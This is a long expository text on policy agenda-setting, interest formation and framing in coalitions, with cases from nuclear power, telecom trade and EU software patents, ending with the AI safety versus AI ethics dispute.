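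Budget analysts estimate what every proposal will cost the federal government. They counted treating patients who had been going without care as new spending, and they gave no credit for better health or for social workers charging less than psychiatrists. The cost therefore came up automatically, while supporters had to work hard to get anyone to discuss the benefits.

Leaders can use timing in a similar way. When the Clinton administration wanted permanent normal trade relations with China, it first worked on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which did not depend on Congress. By the time the trade bill came up, supporters could say that voting against it meant continuing a fight opponents had already lost. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, the success of this tactic frustrated labour unions and environmental groups.

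### New images and new institutions

Rules keep a subject in place only while the same people are in charge of it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones use the concepts of policy images and venues to explain how that can change. A policy image is the way people understand and discuss a policy, much like the issue definition introduced earlier. A venue is an institution that can make binding decisions about the policy, such as a congressional committee, a court or a state government. A small group of officials and companies can hold what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly, dominating a policy for decades, if one venue controls it and everyone there shares a favourable image of it.

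American nuclear power was once such a monopoly. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their later book, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall that Americans in 1955 expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Its favourable image also included jobs, cleaner air and independence from imported oil. Once Congress committed to the technology, public attention fell, and the Atomic Energy Commission, a few congressional committees and the industry's experts worked out the details. While nuclear power looked like a technical matter, outsiders had little claim to a say in it.

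From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised doubts about safety. According to Cairney, they used public hearings on plant licences to make their case, and negative press articles came to outnumber positive ones in the 1970s. More congressional committees took an interest. Courts applied the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 to licences the commission had already granted, and states and towns used planning laws to delay construction.

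Each new institution had its own concerns. A court could ask whether the commission had followed environmental law, and a town could ask about the land next door. Neither had to decide whether nuclear electricity was cheap. Their involvement added authority to the safety image, which gave the next institution a reason to step in. Baumgartner and Mahoney add that policymakers pay more attention to an aspect of an issue when they see colleagues doing so. Attention can therefore rise quickly across a whole government.

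The accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979 fixed the new image in the public's mind, but the decline had already begun. Cairney dates the last decision to build a new American plant to 1977.

A competing explanation is that utilities had economic reasons to cancel plants regardless of public opinion, since construction costs were high and demand for electricity was lower than expected. The two explanations are hard to separate, because safety rules and court delays also made plants more expensive. In France only two plants were ever cancelled, and by 2000 nuclear power supplied more than 75 percent of the country's electricity, while in the United States it had never supplied more than 20 percent. Energy decisions were far more centralized in France, so opponents had fewer places to challenge them. But France also had little oil or gas of its own, which gave it a stronger reason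 to continue with nuclear power.

Tobacco is a useful second case because the companies' interest in selling cigarettes never changed. Congress had long left tobacco to its agriculture committees, which saw it as a valuable crop. From the mid-1970s, health committees held more hearings on tobacco than agriculture committees did. Mississippi's attorney general later developed new legal arguments against the companies, and Baumgartner and Jones largely credit these arguments for the national tobacco settlement. The companies lost ground because people who had never depended on tobacco gained a say in tobacco policy.

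To track such changes, Baumgartner and Jones coded decades of coverage in the *New York Times* and in an index of popular magazines, along with congressional records. Press coverage is an imperfect measure of what legislators care about, but it does not depend on how they vote. That independence matters for the salience argument, because salience inferred from the votes themselves could be used to explain any result after the fact but not to predict one.

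### How far salience goes

A change in salience can produce a new majority without changing any actor's interests, but that majority may not last. If w falls back to 0.05, the populists return to the industry allies. Nuclear power is attracting interest again, this time as a reliable source of electricity during the move away from fossil fuels, although Bullock and Courtel note in *Using Consensus Messaging and Social Identity to Influence Perceptions about Nuclear Power* that many Democrats remain unconvinced.

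Governments often respond to a burst of public concern by creating agencies and passing laws, which can remain after public attention fades. A majority that lasts only one summer can therefore affect an industry for decades.

Opponents can try to change the subject too. In a debate on a constitutional amendment to ban gay marriage, the Democratic senator Patrick Leahy said the issue was states' rights, a principle conservatives usually champion. John Cornyn, a Republican, said it was the protection of children. Berry and colleagues point out that everyone knew what the debate was really about. If both sides draw attention to the aspects that favour them, the effects may largely cancel out.

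A surge of attention can also accompany a change that has little to do with salience. In the late 1990s, environmental groups and car makers formed what Baumgartner and colleagues call an odd alliance to reduce the sulphur in American petrol. Hardly anyone had cared about sulphur a few years earlier, but in December 1999 President Clinton approved rules that cut the permitted level by 90%. In the meantime, researchers had found that cleaner engines would work best with low-sulphur fuel, and the environmental groups had persuaded one another that they could win. These new beliefs explain the alliance at least as well as the new attention does.

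Raising the salience of an issue also works only on concerns people already have. Magnuson's argument succeeded because senators already cared about the powers of the Senate. The populists in the example could change sides because they already wanted the states to have full authority. If they had wanted (2, 0), they would have lost nothing from the ban at any value of w, and the progressives would have had to persuade them to want something else.

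## How groups and firms work out what their interests are

A bloc that has no objection to a policy can later turn against it, either because its goals change or because it changes its mind about what the policy will do. Even a company that only ever wants profit can change its mind about a policy's effects.

### The same goal on both sides

Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to support a licensing rule. If the rule keeps smaller rivals out, it entrenches the company's position and is worth 30. If the rivals get their licences anyway, the rule only adds cost, and the company loses 20. Let *p* be the probability the company gives to entrenchment. The rule's expected value is then

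30*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 20

This is zero when *p* is 0.4, so the company supports the rule above that point and opposes it below. At 0.3 it expects to lose 5. If its advisers persuade it that *p* is 0.5, it expects to gain 5 and changes sides, even though the rule and its goal of making a profit are the same as before.

A bargaining theorist can accept this, because only a belief has changed. But it matters where the 0.5 came from. If the advisers studied what similar rules had done in other industries, the company learned something. If they told a persuasive story about how responsible market leaders always gain from regulation, framing changed the company's belief. Managers often get both the evidence and the story from the same people in the same meeting.

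### Where ideas enter the calculation

The economist Dani Rodrik argues that every model of vested interests already contains ideas, though the people who build the models seldom mention them. He starts from the standard problem of an actor who chooses political actions *a*, such as lobbying or campaign contributions, so as to

maximise U(α*c*), subject to φ(*a*, *c*; θ) ≤ 0 and α = g(*a*, *c*; θ)

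Here *c* is the surplus the economy produces and α is the share of it that the actor can take, so the actor ends up with α*c*. U measures how much the actor values that amount. φ is an economic model of how much surplus is possible, given people's actions and the outside conditions θ, and g is a political model of how actions turn into a share. A lobbyist needs both models, because half of a market worth 100 is less than 40 percent of a market worth 150.

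Ideas affect the utility function U because people need a sense of who they are before they can judge what is good for them. We can usually assume that a producer wants profit, but people in politics may want power, reputation, a long career or the good of the country. Rodrik cites the social theorist Jon Elster's point that French nobles in the 17th century may have cared about honour and glory as much as about money. Which outcomes a person counts as gains may also depend on whether she thinks of herself mainly as a worker or as an evangelical Christian.

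The two models are also ideas. In the 1950s and 1960s, many governments in poor countries planned their economies partly because they believed that producers hardly responded to prices. Research later showed that poor people respond to prices as much as rich people do, and policy began to move towards markets. Similarly, an autocrat taxes his subjects heavily if he thinks they cannot avoid paying and more lightly if he thinks they can, even though he is equally greedy in both cases.

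Finally, an actor can choose only actions that somebody has thought of, but politicians can invent new ones. In the 1970s China's government required farmers to deliver grain at fixed prices. Freeing the prices would have made farming more efficient, but it would also have deprived the state of revenue and city workers of cheap food, so a theorist of vested interests would expect the leadership to refuse. But farmers were already illegally selling their surplus at market prices, and planners noticed that this made the farmers richer without harming the state. The government kept the compulsory deliveries and legalized the sale of anything beyond them at market prices.

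The Chinese leaders presumably wanted to stay in power both before and after the reform. The case therefore counts against inferring policies directly from interests, but not against the claim that interests are fixed, which only a change in U would contradict.

Rodrik also objects that theorists of vested interests explain reforms after the fact. When a reform passes despite powerful opponents, they conclude that the opponents were not so powerful or did not really lose. The complaint is fair, but people who credit ideas for reforms can make the same mistake, because they can nearly always find a new idea to credit for a new policy.

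One of his puzzles is that elites often resist a change and then profit from it. When Park Chung-Hee took power in South Korea in 1961, he jailed the country's leading businessmen and released them only after they had promised to invest in particular industries. The economy then prospered, and the investments hardly left them worse off. The businessmen may have misjudged their own interests, or they may have understood that investing would pay only if the others invested too, but lacked the coordination to do it.

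### Beliefs about the world and ideas about oneself

Mukand and Rodrik (2018), in *The Political Economy of Ideas*, divide the politics of ideas into two kinds. Worldview politics is a contest over people's beliefs about what policies do. Identity politics appeals to people's sense of who they are, including their pride and feeling of being victims. Politicians search for "memes": stories, slogans and cues that change a belief or bring out an identity.

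Ash, Mukand and Rodrik (2023), in *Economic Interests, Worldviews, and Identities*, develop the model further. In their version, a politician who represents the rich wants a policy, such as a tax cut, that always benefits the rich but benefits the poor only if the economy works in a certain way. The poor are the majority, and at first they doubt that the economy works that way.

For example, suppose a poor voter has an income of 50 under the current policy. With the tax cut, she would have 60 if it produced growth and 40 if it did not. She puts the chance of growth at 0.3, so she expects 46 and votes no. A worldview campaign that raises her estimate to 0.4 increases her expected income to 48, which is still less than 50. An identity campaign might instead give her satisfaction worth 3 from siding with people of her own religion, many of them rich. Added to the original 46, that makes 49,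 which is also not enough. With both campaigns, the total is 51, and she votes yes.

In the full model, the campaigns can also strengthen each other directly. A voter who takes pride in her group's wealth feels prouder if she believes the policy will make the group richer.

In this model, identity politics mostly changes how salient a voter's identity is, rather than her goals. The voter belongs to her religion before the campaign starts, and the campaign makes that membership count in her decision. Ash and colleagues stress that their argument is compatible with rational-choice theory. A bargaining theorist would have more trouble explaining a campaign that created a new attachment.

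Ash and colleagues tested the model on 60,000 televised political advertisements from American localities between 2000 and 2018. In the places that competition from Chinese imports hit hardest, Republicans advertised more on gun rights and on moral issues such as abortion. Advertisements that combined moral issues with taxes and deficits also became more common. Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem suggest that voters' priorities did not drive the increase.

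This is good evidence about what politicians choose to talk about, but it does not show that the advertisements changed anyone's beliefs or goals. Bargaining theorists would also expect politicians to pick whichever message wins votes. Ash and colleagues point out, too, that case studies seldom specify how to tell an explanation based on ideas from one based on interests. A company that lobbies for a policy may have had a stake in it all along, or it may have adopted an idea about what its interests were.

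### How telephone companies and airlines came to favour competition

In *Firm Interests in Uncertain Times* (2008), the political scientist Cornelia Woll looked for companies whose lobbying did not match what they stood to gain or lose. She examined American and European telephone companies and airlines, many of which came to support opening markets that had long protected them.

Until the 1980s hardly anyone thought of a telephone call or a flight as trade. In most countries a single company, often owned by the state, ran the telephone network and arranged with its foreign counterparts how to connect calls. Pairs of governments decided which airlines could fly between their countries, how often, and with how many aircraft and stops. Then governments began to negotiate over services much as they did over goods. The General Agreement on Trade in Services took effect in January 1995, and separate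 talks on telecommunications ran until 1997. Air routes stayed outside the General Agreement, but the United States offered individual countries "open skies" agreements, which let any airline from either country fly the routes between them.

The companies had a lot to lose. European telephone monopolies would face competitors at home, and European airlines depended on subsidies. American long-distance companies already had competitors but still earned their largest international profits under the old system. In 1995 that system required them to pay foreign carriers a net $5.4 billion, and the American companies passed the cost on to their customers.

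The regional Bell companies, which ran local telephone networks in the United States, are the most puzzling case. They had bought shares in established telephone companies in countries such as Mexico and New Zealand, where weak competition kept profits high. A worldwide agreement was likely to bring new competitors into those markets. Yet three of them actively supported the agreement, including NYNEX, which had the most extensive foreign investments of the group.

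At first, few of these companies knew what to think. One early lobbyist told Woll about getting a book on the world trade rules to learn what they were. Another recalled that few trade officials or telecommunications people had worked in both fields. Company representatives who read a draft of the services agreement feared "that our entire business could be traded off against bananas".

European companies mostly ignored the negotiations until the mid-1990s. They became active once they knew when competition would reach their home markets. For telephone companies in the European Union, the date was 1 January 1998. A member of their association's working group told Woll that certainty about the date made it possible to agree on common international goals. Airlines faced competition from 1 April 1997, and by the late 1990s they were proposing a more open transatlantic market than American airlines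 wanted. The regional Bell companies changed course while preparing for the American Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened their markets.

Officials helped some firms work out what their interests were. In 1992 and 1993 the European Commission brought the heads of the telephone operators together to discuss reform. Companies like France Télécom agreed to give up their monopolies in exchange for more freedom from their own governments. A Commission official admitted that the companies did not know what this would mean in practice. The 1993 compromise let the monopolies last until 1998, which seemed a long way off.

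Some companies may have changed their stated positions without changing their preferences. In *Firm Interests*, the book that grew out of this research, Woll argues that European companies paid lip service to open markets to stay on good terms with EU officials, and that American companies adapted their demands to their government's agenda.

Airlines also learned from a competitor. American carriers at first disliked open skies because they were used to giving up a route only in exchange for one of equal value. Then the Dutch airline KLM and the American airline Northwest used one of the first open skies agreements to join their networks through Amsterdam, Detroit and Minneapolis. Passengers connected from many other cities, and both airlines made a lot of money. Rivals that had opposed the alliance began to look for partners of their own.

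The telephone companies had no such clear example to follow. They made their decisions during the internet bubble, when analysts advised everyone to expand abroad. One business representative later said that billions had gone into nothing.

### Did the companies just learn what paid?

A sceptic would call all of this ordinary learning. Everyone could see KLM's profits. Once a government had set a date for ending a company's monopoly, lobbying could not save it, so the company might as well seek gains abroad.

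Woll concedes much of this. She writes that the arrival of competition set off the companies' learning, and that new beliefs and identities did not cause their new behaviour. In *Learning to Act on World Trade*, she also tries to separate a company's stable interests from its preferences and strategic choices. On that view, the companies' preferences about trade policy changed, but their underlying interests may well have stayed the same.

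The sceptic has more trouble explaining when companies changed their views on world trade. They did so when they were about to face competition at home, largely regardless of how much they had invested or earned abroad. The regional Bell companies had foreign investments that gave them a reason to oppose the agreement, but they went along with it and insisted on terms that mirrored the American law of 1996. They may have judged that going along would let them influence the details. This would still be a strategy for profit, but nobody could have deduced it from their financial accounts.

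A later airline case looks more like a difference in goals. When the British entrepreneur Richard Branson wanted to start Virgin America, which would fly between San Francisco and New York, the major American airlines opposed it. JetBlue supported it, even though it earned about a third of its revenue from coast-to-coast flights and had the most to lose. Woll argues that low-cost airlines see themselves as defenders of competition. That may be right, but a young airline could also expect to profit from a principle that lets new airlines in.

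The clearest changes of goal took place in state-owned companies. In the early 1990s most European national airlines operated as public services with little concern for profit, but a few years later they were competing for it. Their managers adapted because governments and the European Commission had changed the rules, not because political argument had won them over. If persuasion was decisive, it probably worked earlier, when reformers convinced governments that these services should be businesses.

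Many companies supported open markets because they thought open markets were coming anyway, and their support helped governments overcome the remaining opposition. A campaign that makes a reform look inevitable can win over companies that still dislike it, without changing their goals.

Much of this evidence comes from interviews that Woll held in 2002 and 2003, several years after most of the decisions, when the outcomes were already known. A manager who remembers that the company had to change its thinking may be describing a real change of outlook, or may be presenting a calculation as one because it sounds better.

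### Why a grievance needs an explanation

Companies have accountants to help them work out their interests, but scattered individuals with a common problem may not know that others share it. Kapczynski (2008) argues in *The Access to Knowledge Mobilization and the New Politics of Intellectual Property* that a group must interpret its interests before it can act on them, and must also have a theory of how to advance them.

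Her example is a poor man who needs a medicine that costs ten times what he earns in a day. He might conclude that his wages are too low, that the medicine is too expensive, that God is angry with him, or that medical research simply costs this much. The first conclusion could lead him to join a union and the second to campaign against the manufacturer. If he reaches either of the others, he has nobody to organise against.

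Kapczynski studies the access-to-knowledge movement, in which AIDS activists, farmers, students and free-software programmers opposed the growth of patents and copyright. Many legal scholars had thought such a movement unlikely because, as in Stigler's example of oil quotas, each member of the public loses only a little from stronger patents and copyright, often far in the future. One of them, Yochai Benkler, had written that the users of information would never band together to expand their rights.

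They did band together, and they had some success. According to Kapczynski, campaigners helped cut the price of AIDS medicines in developing countries by more than 95 percent. They also won the first amendment to a core agreement of the World Trade Organization, TRIPS, which requires member countries to grant strong patents and copyrights.

People with an urgent stake in South Africa's AIDS crisis did not all blame patents. Senior officials responded to the crisis and the cost of treatment by denying that HIV causes AIDS, blaming poverty instead and calling the drugs toxic. Activists who saw the same patients and the same prices concluded that the problem was patent law and trade rules.

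Under either interpretation, the patients wanted to live, so their case concerns beliefs about causes. Some of the other supporters, who were neither ill nor farmers, may have acquired a new goal. The legal scholar James Boyle called for a change that "transforms even our perceptions of self-interest". He compared the public domain, the material that nobody owns, to the environment, a concept that people had to invent before they could defend it. Someone who learns to see songs, seeds and software as parts of one shared inheritance may want to protect it for its own sake.

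Kapczynski considers how a theorist of fixed interests might reply. Some members of the movement had immediate material stakes, and the internet and cheap flights had made it easier to organise. Fixed interests also easily explain why companies that had invested in open-source software joined the fight against software patents in Europe. She answers that most of the groups had tiny budgets compared with the industry's, and that many of their members were campaigning to benefit other people. The second point is weaker than it looks, because concern for others can be a fixed interest too. Kapczynski had done advocacy work with some of these groups, so she knew them well but was not a neutral observer.

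She makes the same argument about companies. A business that produces information can earn money from patents and copyrights, or seek public grants and prizes. Exclusive rights are expensive to enforce, and they raise the price of the information a company buys as well as what it sells, so it is hard to calculate which system pays better. In the 1980s, when free-market ideas were popular, property rights seemed the natural answer. Film studios, publishers, software companies and drug makers at first saw one another as unlikely allies, but they came to present themselves as "intellectual property industries" and lobbied together for TRIPS.

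William Landes and Richard Posner, who use economics to study law, provide some unexpected support. They thought copyright owners would always lobby harder than copiers, but a constant pressure cannot explain why copyright began to expand much faster about thirty years before Kapczynski wrote. To explain the timing, they pointed to political forces and ideology, including the rise of free-market thinking in the late 1970s.

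A company's interpretation of its interests can also hurt it later. Drug makers promoted TRIPS by arguing that strong patents would benefit poor countries. Once activists showed that patients there could not afford the drugs, the companies could hardly reply that poor countries did not matter. They offered donations, then lower prices, and eventually licences for other manufacturers to make cheap copies, which they had firmly refused to grant a few years before. Mukand and Rodrik make the general point that ideas can "bite" the interests that spread them.

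### What happens as effects become measurable

If frames work by filling gaps in what people know, they should matter less as people learn more. Kapczynski accepts a version of this. She thinks that in settled times it is often adequate to assume that established organisations have fixed interests, and that framing matters more when conditions are uncertain.

Suppose the AI company from the first example put the probability of entrenchment at 0.3 because it knew of 10 similar rules, 3 of which had entrenched the leading firms. A trade association then runs a campaign that sways the managers as much as 4 more cases of entrenchment would. Their estimate rises to 7/14, or 0.5, and the company changes sides. If the company had instead known of 100 similar rules, 30 of which had entrenched the leading firms, the same campaign would have raised the estimate only to 34/104, or about 0.33. The company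 would still have expected to lose about 3.7 and would have stayed opposed.

Eckhardt's *Firm preference formation and external trade policy making* offers some evidence for this from lobbying by European goods producers. It challenges the view that political institutions shape what companies want from trade policy. When a decision was imminent and narrow in scope, and would directly hurt a company's income, the company usually had very clear preferences, whatever the institutional setting. Eckhardt allows that institutions may explain shifting preferences in long, complicated multilateral negotiations, such as those Woll studied.

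The two sets of findings fit together well, but differences between the cases complicate the comparison. Woll studied companies that sold services, while Eckhardt studied companies that made goods. Eckhardt's clearest cases also involve companies about to lose money, and a threatened loss may focus a company's attention even when the size of the loss is uncertain.

American airlines argued about the principle of equal exchange while nobody knew what effects open skies would have. The argument faded after KLM and Northwest showed how profitable an alliance could be, and by the time of Woll's interviews the international carriers agreed that the policy had served them well.

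However, people can see the same figures and still disagree. Rodrik observes that everyone lived through the same recession after the 2008 financial crisis, yet relatively few people changed their minds about whether governments regulated banks too much or too little. Similarly, if a small AI company closes a year after a licensing rule takes effect, one manager at a larger company may see proof that the rule keeps rivals out, while another sees proof that its costs are ruinous. They can keep counting closures and still disagree unless they also agree on how many companies would have closed without the rule.

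Firms that are uncertain about their interests may also change position for reasons other than framing. Woll found that companies facing an unfamiliar negotiation at first did little except watch their competitors and talk to officials. Some later joined in for fear of being left behind. A whole industry can change sides through imitation, without anyone having offered its members a new understanding of the issue.

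A company can see the cost of complying with a safety rule in its accounts within a year or two, but some effects of a rule may never become measurable. If the rule is meant to prevent a rare disaster and no disaster happens, supporters will credit the rule and opponents will say there was never any danger. Companies will therefore probably become hard to persuade about the costs fairly soon, while frames about the danger could remain influential for much longer.

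## How allies agree on a frame and fall out over it

American peace groups in the 1980s all wanted to prevent nuclear war, but they could not agree on what to blame for the threat, and each diagnosis implied a different campaign. Some blamed the United States, some the Soviet Union and some both. Others blamed the defence industry, capitalism, runaway technology or a general decline in morality.

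These groups had no exemptions or subsidies to divide, yet they fought bitterly over what the problem was. The framing account predicts such quarrels better than the fixed-interest account, although such groups can still compete for donors, members and attention.

### Diagnosis, remedy and motive

In 1986 the sociologist David Snow and colleagues coined the term "frame alignment" for connecting an organisation's view of an issue with the views of people it wants to recruit. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, describe four ways of doing this. Bridging links unconnected groups that already think alike, as West German campaigners against the World Bank did with peace, ecology, women's and labour groups. Amplification emphasises a value people already hold, often through a slogan. Extension adds the concerns of possible recruits to the campaign. Transformation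 replaces an old understanding with a new one.

A bargaining theorist can accept most of this. Amplification makes a concern more salient, and extension looks much like offering a new partner something it wants. Only transformation could clearly give people new goals, and Benford and Snow found few studies that dealt with it explicitly.

Frame extension also led to disputes about ideological purity and turf in both the disarmament movement and a movement to reform Catholic worship. In the American labour movement of 1866 to 1886, ordinary members extended the frame themselves, in a direction their leaders disliked.

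To act together, people need a diagnosis (what is wrong and who is to blame), a remedy and a motive for joining in. They can have one without the others. Dutch farmers in one survey blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government, which made it hard to organise them against either.

The reasons a movement gives people to act can also undermine each other. Disarmament activists told people that the nuclear threat was severe and urgent, that protest could work, and that everyone had a duty to act. The more they stressed the threat's severity and urgency, the less they themselves believed that protest could work. They made up for this by talking more about duty.

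A clear diagnosis or remedy seems to help a group succeed. Daniel Cress and David Snow compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and found six combinations of conditions that led to success. Clear framing appeared in more of these combinations than any other condition, including tactics and political allies. The sample is small, though, and well-run groups may be better both at framing and at other things that lead to success.

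### Quarrels in the peace movement

In a study of the disarmament movement in Austin, Texas, published in 1993, Robert Benford distinguished disputes over the diagnosis of the problem, disputes over the remedy, and what he called frame resonance disputes, which concern how to present the cause so as to mobilise the most people. Peace groups often invited former insiders such as Admiral Eugene Carroll to speak at rallies, because audiences trusted them on weapons. Activists who agree on the diagnosis and the remedy can still disagree about whether such speakers attract more people than they put off.

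Benford found such disputes throughout the movement. They affected how it was organised, which groups worked together and how members saw themselves. He concluded that the disputes both harmed and helped the movement.

A quarrel can help if it ends in a division of labour. The American movement against the death penalty split into abolitionists, who wanted to end executions, and litigators, who tried to save their clients one at a time. The two groups disagreed about the remedy but kept in touch and recognised that they needed each other.

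Disagreements about the diagnosis are probably harder to settle this way, because each group thinks the other is working on the wrong problem. NIPP (2025), published by an American security think tank, describes a division among disarmament advocates that resembles the old one. Some focus on the weapons, and others on the political conditions that make leaders want them.

The most persuasive frame does not necessarily win such a quarrel. The sociologist Stephen Valocchi studied how the American civil rights movement came to focus on rights and integration, and his explanation fits bargaining theory well. He concluded that this frame won because of who controlled the funding, which organisations political elites favoured and which ones they repressed.

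Neither study shows how often quarrels break up a coalition. Benford (1997) complained that scholars of framing had neglected systematic empirical work. Trahan's *An Experimental Test on the Effects of Digital Framing Disputes* reports that most research on these disputes still consists of case studies of groups that met in person.

### Shared beliefs and vague ideas

The political scientist Paul Sabatier thought beliefs hold allies together. His advocacy coalition framework, first published in 1988, sorts beliefs into three layers. The deepest contains general values, such as the relative importance of liberty and equality. The middle layer, the policy core, contains beliefs about one field of policy, such as how serious a problem is and whether government or the market should deal with it. The surface layer covers details such as budgets and administrative rules.

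Allies share the policy core, so they should argue mostly about details and give those up first when they have to compromise. In Leifeld's (2017) summary of the framework in *Discourse Network Analysis*, a policy field usually has two to five such coalitions, which last for decades and learn mainly from their own members. Sabatier and his co-author Hank Jenkins-Smith also expected leaders of groups with a cause to be less free to change position than leaders of groups with material interests, which would make it easier for a company to leave an alliance than for a church.

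The political scientists Daniel Béland and Robert Cox use the term "coalition magnet" for an idea so vague that groups with different interests can each read it their own way. Skilled politicians use such ideas to bring those groups together. "Sustainability," for example, can mean less pollution to an environmentalist and steady long-term growth to a company. *How framing strategies foster robust policy ideas* (Béland and Cox 2024) traces how sustainability and solidarity began as broad concepts for building coalitions and later became popular ways to justify all sorts of proposals.

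A coalition magnet should attract less support once somebody has to say exactly what it means. European governments all professed solidarity over asylum, but in September 2015 a majority voted to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers among the member states over the objections of four governments. A year later Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic proposed "flexible solidarity", under which each country would decide what to contribute. All the governments still used the word "solidarity", but they no longer had a common policy.

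The timing of a split can therefore help show what held a coalition together. A coalition built on a vague idea is at risk of splitting when the allies start drafting a law. Allies who share beliefs should stay together through the drafting but may part when events discredit those beliefs. Allies who had merely struck a bargain should leave when someone makes them a better offer.

Allies can also agree on something quite precise without sharing a diagnosis. *Additional Insights Into Problem Definition and Positioning From Social Science* (Quissell, 2017) gives the example of the global movement against AIDS, which included gay rights activists and evangelical Christians. They argued fiercely over whether to promote condoms or abstinence, but they could all support antiretroviral treatment because it kept people alive and required no agreement about sex. A drug is much easier to specify than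 solidarity, so this alliance was less likely to split over the details.

### How the opponents of software patents argued

The European Union's fight over software patents let researchers measure how far allies agree. In 2002 the European Commission proposed a directive on patenting "computer-implemented inventions". Large companies such as Siemens, Nokia and Microsoft mostly supported it. Small software firms, free-software programmers and campaign groups opposed it.

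When the Commission consulted the public online, 91 percent of the 1,450 responses rejected software patents, though most people had expected patent specialists to settle the matter quietly. The European Parliament's amendments reversed the directive's purpose, and the Commission and the Council, which represents the member governments, removed almost all of them. In July 2005 Parliament rejected the directive by 648 votes to 14.

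In *Political discourse networks and the conflict over software patents in Europe*, Leifeld and Haunss collected 124 newspaper articles on the conflict from Germany, Britain, France and Poland. For each claim that came with a reason, they recorded who made it, when, what the argument was and whether it supported the directive. They dropped 17 ambiguous claims, which left 338.

They then built a network by linking actors who used the same argument on the same side. The strength of the link between actors *a* and *b* is

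w(*a*, *b*) = (number of arguments both use for the directive) + (number both use against it)

Suppose a campaign group says the directive would hurt small firms and innovation, a programmer says it would hurt small firms and create monopolies, and Siemens says it would help innovation. The campaign group and the programmer share one argument, so their link has strength 1. Neither has a link to Siemens. In a separate conflict network, the campaign group and Siemens have a link of strength 1 because they make opposite claims about innovation.

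On average, a pair of opponents of the directive shared 0.87 arguments and a pair of supporters shared 0.84. An opponent and a supporter shared only 0.01 but disagreed on 0.67, so the two camps were drawing opposite conclusions about the same subjects.

The method produces part of this pattern. It codes every claim as either for or against the directive, so two consistent opponents can never be recorded as disagreeing, however much they differ over what should replace it. Leifeld points out in a later chapter that coding arguments about a single issue tends to produce two camps by design. The difference between 0.87 and 0.84 is also small, and the network measures what people said to newspapers, which does not show that they coordinated.

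In all three waves of press coverage, opponents outnumbered supporters, and the opponents' arguments overlapped more. About 20 opponents and about 10 supporters appeared in each of the first two waves, and 36 opponents and 26 supporters appeared in the last. The supporters' arguments were scattered, and by the end only one trade association, EICTA, combined them all.

The opponents also took over arguments that industry needed. The table shows how often each side used the most common ones.

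| Argument | Against the directive | For the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness of small firms | 41 | 14 |
| Innovation and spread of knowledge | 29 | 18 |
| Monopolies | 23 | 1 |
| Democratic procedure | 20 | 2 |
| Economic growth and stability | 13 | 14 |
| Competitiveness of the European economy | 7 | 17 |
| Research and development | 7 | 14 |

The opponents argued that patents would hold innovation back, because small firms were the source of European innovation and could not afford to use the patent system. Most economists and lawyers thought patents encouraged innovation, so industry might have expected the subject to favor its side. The opponents also connected their argument to monopolies, jobs, consumer rights and democracy. Their arguments covered more subjects than the supporters' and were more tightly linked. In the core of the network, each of the opponents' arguments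 had links to 5.3 others on average, compared with 4.2 for the supporters'.

### What industry lost, and why

The vote of 648 to 14 makes the opponents' victory look bigger than it was. Many who wanted software patents also voted to reject the directive, because they feared that Parliament would amend it again. EICTA welcomed the result. Leifeld and Haunss themselves suggest that the 4 million euros the software industry spent in the last phase may have prevented a law that clearly prohibited software patents. The European Patent Office went on granting many patents on software-related inventions under its existing rules. Both camps preferred those rules to the other side's law, so they voted together.

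Still, industry had wanted a directive and did not get it. Material interests explain much of who took which side. Leifeld and Haunss (2010), in *A Comparison between Political Claims Analysis and Discourse Network Analysis*, averaged the positions each type of actor took in the same newspaper articles. Small firms appeared only as opponents. Large companies, business associations and lawyers mostly supported the directive, though each group included some opponents. The lawyers could expect extra work from software patents.

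But the two sides disagreed about what small firms would gain. Supporters argued, plausibly, that patents would help these firms attract venture capital. A programmer with three employees could not easily calculate whether that would outweigh the cost of lawsuits, and the opponents gave him an answer with their story.

Business interests explain less about the members of Parliament, who joined the opponents from all the major party groups. Party discipline was weak, and by the end many members no longer followed their own parties' specialists on the directive. Leifeld and Haunss think the opponents' dominance of the debate was a key factor, but admit they cannot measure how much it influenced any individual member.

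The members also had their own stake, because the Commission and the Council had just thrown out their amendments. The argument about democratic procedure gave them a way to defend Parliament's authority, much as Warren Magnuson had given senators a way to defend the Senate's. The framing probably mattered most here, because it connected a technical question about patents to something members already cared about. It made an existing interest more salient, which is consistent with the fixed-interest account.

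### Two diagnoses of AI

The dispute between advocates of AI safety and AI ethics resembles the one in the peace movement. Views vary within each group, but their typical diagnoses are easy to tell apart.

Safety advocates worry that developers will build systems more capable than people without knowing how to control them, and that competition pushes companies to take the risk. They want tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on the most powerful systems and more research on control, and some want a pause. Ethics advocates blame the people and companies that build and use AI today for biased decisions, surveillance and badly paid data work, and they object to the power of a few corporations. They want companies to disclose their training data and answer for harm in court, and they want the people affected to have a say in how AI is used.

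The quarrel became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who published a sharp reply within days. The researchers agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling AI-made content, but objected to its talk of powerful digital minds, which they thought drew attention away from what companies were already doing.

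People who worry about AI bias and people who worry about human extinction can look like allies. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It found that moral views of AI broadly divided between slowing down and speeding up, with both groups on the cautious side. The interviewees worked in AI and were mostly not campaigners, so they may have cared less about differences that matter a great deal to activists.

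### The charge of distraction

When ethics advocates call talk of catastrophe a distraction, they may mean any of several things. One is that attention is limited, so a minister's work on rogue AI takes time away from discrimination in hiring. Another is that a story about a dangerous machine can draw blame away from the company that built it. They also suspect that warnings about a product's enormous power are good advertising for it.

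Safety advocates reply that a government can deal with more than one risk at a time. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which organised a statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023, said the choice was not "either/or" but "yes/and". Safety advocates also argue against waiting for visible harm, because controls on a catastrophic technology have to exist before the catastrophe.

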